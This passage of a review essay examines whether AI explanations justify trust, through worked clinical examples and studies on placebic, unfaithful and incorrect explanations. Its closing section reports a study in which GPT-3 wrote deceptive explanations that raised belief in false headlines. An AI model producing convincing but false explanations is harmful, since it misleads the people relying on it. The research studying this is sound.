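In the second row, half of the explanations have no connection to the model and convince the clinician 90% of the time regardless. A clinician who can't tell which kind they are reading and still assumes an 82% chance is overconfident. In the last row, a convincing explanation provides no information. The clinician does slightly worse than if they always followed the model, because the policy replaces a random tenth of the model's answers with the clinician's less accurate ones.

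The assumption of independence is doubtful. Clinicians judge a panel with the same medical knowledge they use to make their own diagnoses, so they may find explanations unconvincing mostly in cases they also find hard. With the original panel, following only convincing explanations beats always following the model as long as the clinician is right in more than 30% of the unconvincing cases, which is half the assumed 60%.

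A faithful explanation can produce the difference between 90% and 45% only if the model's reasons are worse when it is wrong and the clinician can recognise that. If the model relied on travel history and platelet count to the same degree whether it was right or wrong, a perfectly faithful bar chart would look the same in both cases.

An explanation could also be informative without any link to the model it explains. A language model asked to defend a diagnosis may write a better defence when the patient's record supports the diagnosis. A good defence would then give the clinician a reason to accept that diagnosis, but the clinician would learn nothing about how the diagnostic model works.

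A mediator can therefore justify trust in a system only if the mediator is itself trustworthy. The clinician needs a reason to think the panel is like the one in the first row rather than the one in the last. The clinician can't rely on how convincing the panel is, because all three panels are equally convincing when the model is right.

### What vouches for the explanation?

Developers could check the panel with a second method that explains the first, but then they would have to check the second method too. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call this the transparency regress and describe two ways to end it. Developers can accept some method on faith, or they can keep adding methods until they reach one that people can inspect and audit themselves, though by then the full set of methods would be too unwieldy to use.

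Even a complete chain would work only if justification carried over from each method to the next. If five methods each had an independent 90% chance of being accurate, the chance that all five were accurate would be only about 59%.

The regress is less of a problem if we can check an explanation without relying on another explanation. An engineer can delete the travel history from a patient's record, run the model again, and see whether the probability of dengue falls as the bar chart implies. A hospital can collect past cases in which later tests established the diagnosis, show clinicians the model's answers with the panel, and count how often they find the panel convincing when the model was right and when it was wrong. The hospital could then estimate the 90% and 45% in the example directly from these counts, without anyone needing to understand how LIME works.

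Someone still has to check that the confirmed diagnoses behind such a count are correct, that the past patients resemble future ones, and that the hospital is measuring what it cares about. Jacovi and colleagues list similar requirements for extrinsic trust. Relying on the count therefore means trusting the evaluation instead of the panel.

Durán and Pozzi discuss computational reliabilism, in which people accept that a model is a black box and look for evidence that it is reliable. This evidence comes from technical testing, from the scientific knowledge and practice that go into building and using the system, and from scrutiny by the wider community, including independent testing by regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

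They illustrate the third kind with BenevolentAI, a machine-learning system for drug discovery that identified baricitinib as a promising drug against the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that baricitinib could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients. The scientists could debate this risk without examining the system's internal workings.

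Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two problems. A system can be reliable overall and still miss one patient's cancer, and it is unclear whether physicians are entitled to keep relying on it afterwards. People also rarely have all the relevant evidence, so the few indicators they have can carry too much weight. But the indicators come from different sources, so the case for a system doesn't depend on a single line of evidence. How much this helps depends on how independent the sources are. A regulator that only reads the developer's test results adds less than one that runs its own tests.

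The philosopher Onora O'Neill considered the same regress in human institutions in her BBC lectures. Auditors check accounts, for example, but people can still ask whether the auditors are trustworthy. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), O'Neill concludes that the question "who will guard the guardians?" has no complete answer, and that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete. But the British Academy's *Accuracy, Independence, and Trust* emphasises that trust can still rest on evidence. On this view, a hospital can stop checking when the evidence is good enough for the decision, and it needs better evidence for suspected sepsis than for a mild rash.

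O'Neill also warns that institutions tend to choose performance indicators that are easy to measure. A hospital that chose its explanation panel by how often clinicians found it convincing would risk picking one that convinces them even when the model is wrong.

If a track record can justify trust in the explanation panel, it can also justify trust in the model directly, so it is unclear why anyone needs the panel. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that explainability is not necessary for the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI. He holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, such as a good record. Ning Fan replied that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust at all. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

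In the worked example, Baron is right about the system as a whole, because a record of 700 right answers out of 1,000 justifies 70% confidence without a panel. But the record gives the same figure for every patient, whereas the panel separates answers with an 82% chance of being right from those with a 30% chance. A well-calibrated confidence score can also separate likely successes from likely failures, as Jacovi and colleagues note, so a panel is worth having for this purpose only if it adds information that the score lacks.

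### When honest parties fail to explain

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a formal model to show that an adequate explanation can fail to arrive in time even when both parties are honest and rational and communicate perfectly.

They treat explanation as a search through a network of concepts. The explainer has *N<sub>R</sub>* concepts, one of which the listener does not understand. The two of them share *N<sub>K</sub>* of the others, but don't know which ones or how many. The explainer tries one concept at a time until they find a shared one, then connects it to the unfamiliar concept. If every concept is linked to every other, the expected number of attempts is

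$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

If the explainer has 300 concepts and 10 of them are shared, the search takes about 27 attempts on average. With 600 concepts and still only 10 shared, it takes about 55. Greater expertise can therefore make explanation harder.

Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer explaining a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor during a clinical consultation. The doctor would understand a comparison with seeking second opinions, but the engineer might start with the mathematics and run out of time.

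Each failed attempt also suggests that the two share less than they had hoped. Suppose they initially consider every amount of overlap equally likely. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. If a successful explanation is worth 12 units to them and each attempt uses up 2.5, they should stop after three failures, because the fourth attempt has an expected benefit of only 2.4. But if they share 10 of the other 299 concepts, three attempts will miss all 10 about 90% of the time, so they would usually give up even though an explanation exists. People who are confident that they share a fair amount have reason to continue for longer.

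This proves that explanation can fail under these conditions, but not that it often does. Some of the assumptions make explanation easier than it is in practice, where knowledge is less well connected and listeners may reject a long chain of reasoning. But the explainer in the model searches blindly, while the designer of a diagnostic panel knows that clinicians understand platelet counts and can start there. The claim about expertise also assumes that shared knowledge stays the same as the explainer learns more, which need not be true.

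The result complicates the clinician's policy of following only convincing explanations. An explanation may be unconvincing because the diagnosis is wrong, or because the interface did not produce a good explanation in time. Suppose half of the explanations that would have convinced the clinician fail for lack of time, whether the model is right or wrong. The panel's explanations then convince the clinician in 45% of the cases where the model is right and 22.5% of the cases where it is wrong.

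The model is still right 82% of the time when its explanation is convincing. But when the explanation is unconvincing, the model is now right 62% of the time, slightly more often than the clinician, who is right 60% of the time. A clinician who rejects every answer without a convincing explanation is right 69% of the time, compared with 70% for one who always follows the model. In this case, the clinician can reasonably follow the model without an explanation, based on its record.

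Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who accept an answer without understanding it can't readily adapt it or pass it on. They also worry that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, which may win people's trust and make them less likely to ask for genuine ones later. They recommend that developers build verifiable track records within specific domains, which they suggest may favour specialised systems over general-purpose ones, whose reliability is harder to verify.

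## Do people place their trust in the explanation or in the system?

Researchers can't test whether trust is justified without knowing what the person is trusting. Few experiments have tried to distinguish trust in the explanation from trust in the system. In the most direct of these, researchers asked people where their trust came from.

### Where people say their trust comes from

*When AI Persuades* describes an experiment in which 205 people each worked through 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short written explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, in random order. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose its source from a fixed list: the explanation, their own knowledge, their trust in AI, or something else.

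Participants credited the explanation in 64.5% of their ratings of right answers and 65.0% of their ratings of wrong ones. They named trust in AI much less often, for 10.6% of right answers and 14.4% of wrong ones. When they credited the explanation, their trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they credited their own knowledge, it averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

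Most people said that their trust came from the explanation, but they did not necessarily trust the explanation itself. A person who picks "the explanation" may mean that they believe it, which makes it a trustee, or that it gave them a reason to believe the AI, which makes it a mediator. If these explanations were mediators, they were poor ones, because they produced as much trust in wrong answers as in right ones.

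Two other results suggest that participants were not forming much of an opinion of the AI itself. First, the quality of one answer shifted their trust in the next by only about 0.01 points, when it should have had a larger effect if they were judging the AI. Second, most participants rated their trust in AI in general the same before and after the experiment, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. About 10% moved from some trust to neutral, and about 11% moved the other way. However, participants who didn't notice the errors had no reason to change their minds about the system.

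The near-equal averages apply only to ratings that people attributed to the explanation. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers. On easy questions, trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions wrong answers received slightly more trust than right ones. Wrong answers also received more trust in biology and health (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). People could apparently judge an explanation when they could check it. The participants were not doctors, so the health result may not apply to clinicians.

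The study also relies on people to report what persuaded them, which they may not know. They had to choose one source from a list, even if an explanation had convinced them by agreeing with what they already knew. The paper describes one option as "confidence in the answer" in the procedure but as prior knowledge in the results. Someone could be confident in an answer because of the explanation, in which case 65% is too low. But the researchers had a language model write explanations meant to persuade, which probably raised the figure. The analysis also treats each person's 40 ratings as if they came from 40 different people, which makes the statistically significant differences look more certain than they are.

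### Less trust in the model, but no less reliance

An interface that exposes a model's mistakes should lower people's trust in the model, and so make them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, and could question the model about the papers while editing.

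For one draft they used PaperTrail, an interface that splits both the model's answers and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in an answer that the papers don't support, and shows claims in the papers that the answer left out. For the other draft they used ordinary citations, which opened the relevant passage when clicked.

Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44). To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how similar the edited text was to the original draft, where 1 means that the participant changed nothing. Average similarity was 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not statistically significant.

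Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Learning a new interface may have used up the time people needed for editing. PaperTrail may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', so the effects on editing cancelled out. Or participants may have trusted the interface more while trusting the model less. Someone who expects PaperTrail to flag any serious problem can leave the unflagged parts of the draft alone, even if they distrust the model that wrote it. In that case, PaperTrail would be both a mediator that lowered trust in the model and a trustee that kept reliance up.

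This third explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't measure trust in the interface. The closest measure was usability, which was lower for PaperTrail (4.48) than for citations (5.05). With citations, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation (0.06). This is consistent with something other than trust in the model guiding the editing, but correlations from 26 people are imprecise.

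Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in the drafts and having the interface flag only some of them. People who trust the interface to catch problems should correct the flagged errors and miss more of the unflagged ones than people who have only citations. The researchers could also tell half of the participants that the interface misses one unsupported claim in five. If people edit less because they trust the interface, this half should edit more than the other, even though both use the same model.

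Effort may be a simpler explanation than trust in the interface. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. In their experiments with AI-assisted maze solving, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard enough that checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze alone. Checking a draft against four technical papers is hard work even with PaperTrail. The PaperTrail researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft, and more than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. If effort was the main obstacle, giving people more time or paying them for accuracy should lead them to edit more.

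The drop in trust may also partly reflect annoyance with the interface. Martin-Boyle and colleagues reworded their trust questionnaire to ask only about the language model, but trust in the model still correlated strongly with the usability of the interface, at 0.74 with citations and 0.73 with PaperTrail. Participants complained that the system was slow and PaperTrail's display cluttered, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not have distinguished the model from the interface.

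### Explanations as a substitute for evidence

People who distrust a system can ignore its explanation and look at the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty, but half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to read the two documents the AI had used, then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

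The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of explanation. One justified the verdict, another explained why the AI was more or less certain, and the third, a control, only repeated the verdict and the percentage. In the control group, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the certainty. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the reasons partly replaced reading the evidence. People who saw reasons weren't detectably more likely than the control group to accept wrong verdicts.

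After the eight claims, participants answered ten questions about their trust in the AI system. Those who trusted it more reported using its explanations in more of their decisions (r = 0.26) and the documents in fewer (r = −0.29). Both relationships are weak, accounting for about 7% and 8% of the variation in use.

A mediator is supposed to help people decide whether to trust the system. This result could instead mean that people first decide how far to trust the system and then treat its explanations accordingly. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another described losing trust after seeing that a verdict contradicted the documents, so for that person the checking came first. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so the correlations can't separate these two processes.

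The study's design also affected how much people used the explanations. In early trials, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, because they could judge the claims without it. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit. With unlimited time and the original question, people might have relied on the explanations even less.

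*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints this study. The thesis's overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice therefore comes from the same 208 people and is not a separate finding. Within each of the three groups, the study reports a negative correlation between the same two variables, ranging from −0.17 to −0.35. For the overall correlation to be positive, the groups would need very different averages. Their averages were close, so one set of figures probably has the wrong sign. The positive figure makes more sense, since trusting people would be expected to follow the AI more often.

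### Explanations with no content

If an explanation raises trust without containing any information, the person can't have used it to learn about the system. Researchers call such explanations "placebic", after the placebo in medicine.

The term comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

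| Reason given | Agreed to small favour | Agreed to big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

When the favour was small, an empty reason worked as well as a real one. When it was big, an empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to the form of a request when little is at stake, and pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them. The famous result for small favours rests on groups of 15 or 16 people, and the whole effect of the empty reason comes from five more people saying yes.

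Folkes ran four more studies with the copier study's method, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, compliance depended on which reason the experimenter gave, which suggests that people were listening. A 2024 blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, counted 1,514 citations of the copier study, including unsceptical ones in recent applied research.

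*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw informative ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

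| Response | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Empty explanations raised trust in the algorithm almost as much as informative ones did, and gave people a slightly stronger feeling of understanding. They don't clearly fit the trustee role, because it was trust in the algorithm that rose, and they didn't work as mediators should, because they told people nothing about the system.

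With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described their results but did not test them statistically. The empty explanations also gave users some information, because they included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother. The informative explanations described a calculation that never took place, because the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm. The study therefore compares detailed explanations with vague ones, and neither kind could be faithful to a real system.

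Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, placebic explanations greatly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. The paper also reports that, with chess puzzles, people did better on tests after explanations with real information than after placebic ones. Real content can therefore help people learn even if it adds little to their trust.

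Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. One possible reason is that a specific claim about a song, unlike an empty sentence, gives people something to disagree with.

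The control group in the fact-checking experiment provides a larger, though unintended, test. Its explanations only repeated the verdict and percentage already on the screen. Participants still rated them 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.12 for explanations that justified the verdict. Trust in the AI system was 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 33.4 and 33.9 in the groups that saw reasons, and these differences were not significant. Giving reasons therefore added little to trust beyond what participants reported after seeing the repeated verdict. The experiment had no group without explanatory text, so it can't show whether the repetition itself raised trust.

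Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with both placebic explanations and no explanation. Otherwise, they can't tell whether people responded to the content of an explanation or only to its presence. The copier study also suggests that results from a meal-planning app may not apply to clinicians deciding on treatment, because they have much more reason to pay attention.

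### Measuring trust in each separately

All of these studies included questions about trust, but not always trust in the same thing. The table also includes *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals.

| Study | What people rated their trust in | What they were asked about the explanation or interface |
|---|---|---|
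| *When AI Persuades* | each answer with its explanation | whether it was the source of their trust |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | the language model | how usable the interface was |
| Warren and colleagues | the AI system | how useful and helpful it was |
| Eiband and colleagues | the app and its algorithm | whether it had the right scope and content |
| *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* | the autonomous system | which of two explanations they preferred |

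None of the questions in the last column is about whether people trusted the explanation to be a true account of the system's reasoning. A person can find an explanation useful, or prefer it to another, without believing it is faithful. The question closest to the mediator role came from Warren and colleagues, who asked at the end how helpful the explanations were "in determining how reliable the system was". Even the control group gave an average rating of 3.32 out of 5, so people's own ratings may be a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them judge a system.

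General questionnaires about automation can make it even harder to separate trust in the explanation from trust in the system. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used one to study explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for deciding which settings to try next in an experiment. Total trust scores rose with every format of explanation, and the paper concludes that people trust systems more if the systems provide explanations. But scores also rose on the "propensity to trust" subscale, which covers a person's general readiness to trust automation, and a few explanations of one system should hardly change that. People may have given higher ratings throughout because they liked the explanations.

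A combined score can hide changes in trust. In a hypothetical case, a clinician rates their trust in both the diagnostic model and the panel at 4.5 out of 7. The panel then reveals that the model has been relying on patients' postcodes, and the clinician's trust in the model drops to 3 while their trust in the panel rises to 6. The average is still 4.5, so a researcher who had only the combined score would conclude that the panel had no effect, even though it had done what a mediator should do. A redesign that only made the panel look better might also have raised trust in it to 6 while leaving trust in the model at 4.5. The average would then be 5.25, and the researcher might wrongly report that explanations increase trust in the model.

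Söllner and colleagues' surveys asked students separately about an app and its provider. Researchers could do the same for explanation interfaces by asking clinicians how much they agree that "the model usually names the right disease" and that "the panel shows what led the model to its answer". Martin-Boyle and colleagues call for separate measures of each component like these. But their results suggest that careful wording won't be enough, because ratings of the model followed the usability of the interface even when the questions were only about the model.

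Behaviour can help to separate trust in the explanation from trust in the system. In the fact-checking experiment, one person might accept the AI's verdict without opening the documents, while another reads them first and then accepts it. Both relied on the verdict, but only the first took the explanation's account of the evidence on trust. Recording whether people checked the documents, along with their final decision, would reveal this difference, which a count of accepted verdicts would miss.

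## What happens when the explanation and the system differ in quality?

An experiment that changes only the explanation or only the system can't separate the explanation's role as trustee from its role as mediator. Suppose a hospital tests a faithful and an unfaithful explanation panel with the same good diagnostic model, and clinicians trust the model more with the faithful panel. They may have learned from the panel that the model reasons well, or they may just have liked the panel better. Changing the model behind a faithful panel doesn't solve this, because the panel will show a worse model's worse reasons, and clinicians might be reacting to a panel that looks silly.

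Researchers therefore need to vary both, which gives four combinations.

| Underlying system | Explanation | If the panel works as a mediator | If people trust the panel itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | faithful | high trust in the system | high trust in the panel, so they follow the system |
| poor | faithful | low trust in the system, because its bad reasons are visible | high trust in the panel, so they follow the system |
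| good | unfaithful | trust in the system stays where it was | trust depends on how convincing the panel looks |
| poor | unfaithful | trust in the system stays where it was | trust depends on how convincing the panel looks |

A mediator should help people tell a good system from a poor one, but only when the explanation is faithful. If *T* is average trust in the system, the size of that help is

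$$M = (T_{\text{good, faithful}} - T_{\text{poor, faithful}}) - (T_{\text{good, unfaithful}} - T_{\text{poor, unfaithful}})$$

Suppose clinicians with a faithful panel rate a good model at 5.5 and a poor one at 3.0, while those with an unfaithful panel rate both at 4.5. Then *M* is 2.5, and the panel has worked as a mediator. If clinicians instead rate both models at 5.5 with the faithful panel and 3.5 with the unfaithful one, *M* is zero and their trust depends only on the panel. Real results can fall in between, because people can trust the panel itself and also use it to judge the model.

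Few studies have used poor explanations. A table in *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 earlier experiments with correct explanations and five with incorrect ones.

### Three classifiers and two kinds of highlight

One of those five, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), came close to the full design. Participants acted as a social media administrator and marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then marked the same tweets again with a classifier's verdict next to each. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of classifier and highlighting, and 286 people gave valid answers.

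The best classifier was a neural network that was right 97% of the time. The middle one was a simpler statistical model, deliberately weakened to 76% accuracy. For the worst, the researchers trained the best classifier's network on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time.

Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet. Faithful highlights marked the words that had most influenced the classifier, and random highlights marked four arbitrary words. To check fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. The classification stayed the same for at least 97% of tweets with faithful highlights and for 72% to 77% with random ones.

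The table gives people's stated trust, from a questionnaire, and the share of opportunities in which they changed a right answer to match the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier accuracy | Trust: faithful highlights | Trust: random highlights | Trust: no highlights | Followed into error: faithful | Followed into error: random | Followed into error: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
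| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Accuracy mattered most to stated trust. Every version of a more accurate classifier scored higher than every version of a less accurate one. Highlights never raised trust. Random highlights lowered trust in the medium-accuracy classifier from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful ones left it unchanged. For the most accurate classifier, either kind lowered trust from 3.0 to 2.7. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do, and that even faithful highlights disappoint them because the network relies on statistical patterns.

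These figures give little sign that the highlights mediated trust. The gap in trust between the best and worst classifiers was 0.8 with faithful highlights and 0.7 with random ones, so *M* is only 0.1. The gap was widest, at 1.0, with no highlights. With about 32 people in each group, differences this small could be due to chance.

But explanations had little opportunity to mediate trust in this experiment. Participants had just judged the same tweets themselves, so they could see the classifier's mistakes without an explanation. The highlights also showed which words mattered, but not whether each word counted for or against a tweet being offensive. A network trained on reversed labels probably relies on much the same words as the original, so faithful highlights would look similar for the best and worst classifiers.

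The most striking result is that people who saw faithful highlights followed the best classifier into error at a rate of 0.36, compared with 0.06 for people who saw no highlights, even though they said they trusted it less. A highlighted insult may make a wrong verdict of "offensive" look reasonable. However, each person saw only one error from the best classifier, so if the groups were of equal size, 0.36 represents 11 or 12 people and 0.06 represents two. Each person saw three or four errors from the middle classifier, and highlights made almost no difference to how often people followed it into error. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the measure as ambiguous and highly variable.

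Random highlights sometimes helped. With the middle classifier, people who had made the same mistake as the classifier corrected it in 19% of cases with random highlights, 9% with faithful ones and 5% with none. An explanation that looked absurd may have prompted them to think again.

### When the explanation doesn't fit the advice

In a later experiment, Morrison and colleagues (2023) varied from case to case whether an AI's prediction and its explanation were correct. They asked 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds, to identify 12 birds from photographs. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and then answered again. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect prediction and correct or incorrect explanation.

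About half the participants saw explanations made up of three pictures the AI found similar to the photograph. The researchers called an explanation correct if all three pictures showed the species the AI had predicted, and incorrect if at least two showed other species. The results below use the measures of appropriate reliance from Schemmer and colleagues. The second measure is reversed so that both rows for each group show people changing their first answer.

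| Participants and behaviour | Pictures match the prediction | Pictures don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: switched to the AI's right answer | 56% | 40% |
| Experts: gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 71% | 43% |
| Non-experts: switched to the AI's right answer | 91% | 65% |
| Non-experts: gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 96% | 94% |

Matching pictures made experts more likely to follow the AI, by 16 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Only the 28-point increase was clearly statistically significant. Non-experts gave up their right answers almost every time, whatever the pictures showed. For participants who read written descriptions of the bird instead, the correctness of the explanation changed these percentages by no more than nine points. Similarly, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made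 people follow right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

The experts may have been using the pictures to judge the AI rather than trusting the pictures themselves. In this experiment, a "correct" explanation is one that fits the prediction, which is different from fidelity. The AI chose the pictures by comparing features it had extracted from the photographs. If it predicts a Nashville warbler but the closest pictures show three other species, the mismatch may be an accurate sign that it confuses them with Nashville warblers. An expert who then trusts the prediction less is using the pictures as a mediator.

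In ordinary use, mismatched pictures might well be more common when the AI is wrong. The experiment removed any such link by showing everyone equal numbers of all four combinations, so no one could use the match between pictures and prediction to spot an error. In general, varying explanations and answers independently lets researchers separate their effects, but it also removes the link that makes a mediator useful.

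Explanations can also fit the advice and still be wrong. In *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), 22 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, but its explanation was misleading for six of those. In one puzzle, it correctly rejected the word "flowers" but said the remaining words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

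Students were less accurate when the chatbot gave right answers with misleading explanations. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with good explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI), in which a bad explanation makes people doubt good advice. Yet the students' confidence in their answers did not differ detectably, which suggests they had not noticed anything wrong. They may have been confused about the puzzle rather than suspicious of the chatbot. The misleading explanations also came with different puzzles, which may have been harder.

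### What people learn from wrong explanations

A person who follows correct advice may still learn the wrong reasons for it. Spitzer and colleagues tested this by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified 12 buildings with or without help from the language model GPT-4o, then six more alone, and then described each style in writing. The model's advice was always correct. Its incorrect explanations mentioned features that were visible in the picture but belonged to one of the other styles.

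| Help received | Accuracy on the 12 buildings | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While they had help, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, but about as well as people given advice alone. Most people given incorrect explanations accepted the right answer even though the explanations described a different kind of building.

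The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the study's title suggests. Spitzer and colleagues predicted that incorrect explanations would make people worse at the task afterwards. The gap between 63.3% and 72.5% is in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The clearest harm was in the written descriptions, where people given incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those given advice alone. A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed well with those of two human raters.

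Trust varied little with the quality of the explanations. It averaged 48.8% of the maximum with correct explanations, 47.1% with incorrect ones, and 44.7% with advice but no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. However, the differences are small, and people who had received no AI help averaged 46.3%.

These explanations were wrong about architecture, and people could compare them with a description of each style. Fidelity is harder to judge because users normally can't see what the model computed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated fidelity with a simulated AI that sorted line charts into two classes by their local peaks or troughs. The charts were artificial, so the 200 participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Highlights were supposed to show the part of the chart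 that the AI had used, and they overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions of the AI's decisions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

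With the least faithful highlights, people predicted the AI barely better than chance, but more than a third still felt they understood it. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlights were completely faithful. In the 85% group, average accuracy was 62.5%, and the researchers couldn't establish whether it was really lower than with perfect highlights.

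Faithful highlights alone were not enough either. Only 23 of the 51 people shown perfect highlights predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions correctly, and 11 of those 23 could not name the pattern it used. A faithful panel may fail as a mediator because people can't work out what the highlighted parts have in common.

This also helps to explain why trust in Papenmeier and colleagues' middle classifier fell. "The" and "today" are obviously odd reasons to call a tweet offensive, so the random highlights were implausible as well as unfaithful. With the artificial charts, people had no idea what a sensible highlight would look like. Baer and colleagues note that incorrect explanations increased trust in some earlier studies, while nonsensical ones reduced it in others. These findings may differ partly because people could recognise the fault in some studies but not in others.

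### Convincing explanations that mislead

An explanation that is plausible but wrong is more dangerous than random highlights. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because..." for both true and false statements. In their experiment, 1,192 people rated how true a news headline or trivia statement was from 1 to 5, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some also saw an explanation.

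A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanations therefore persuaded people beyond the verdict alone, though the verdict had the larger effect.

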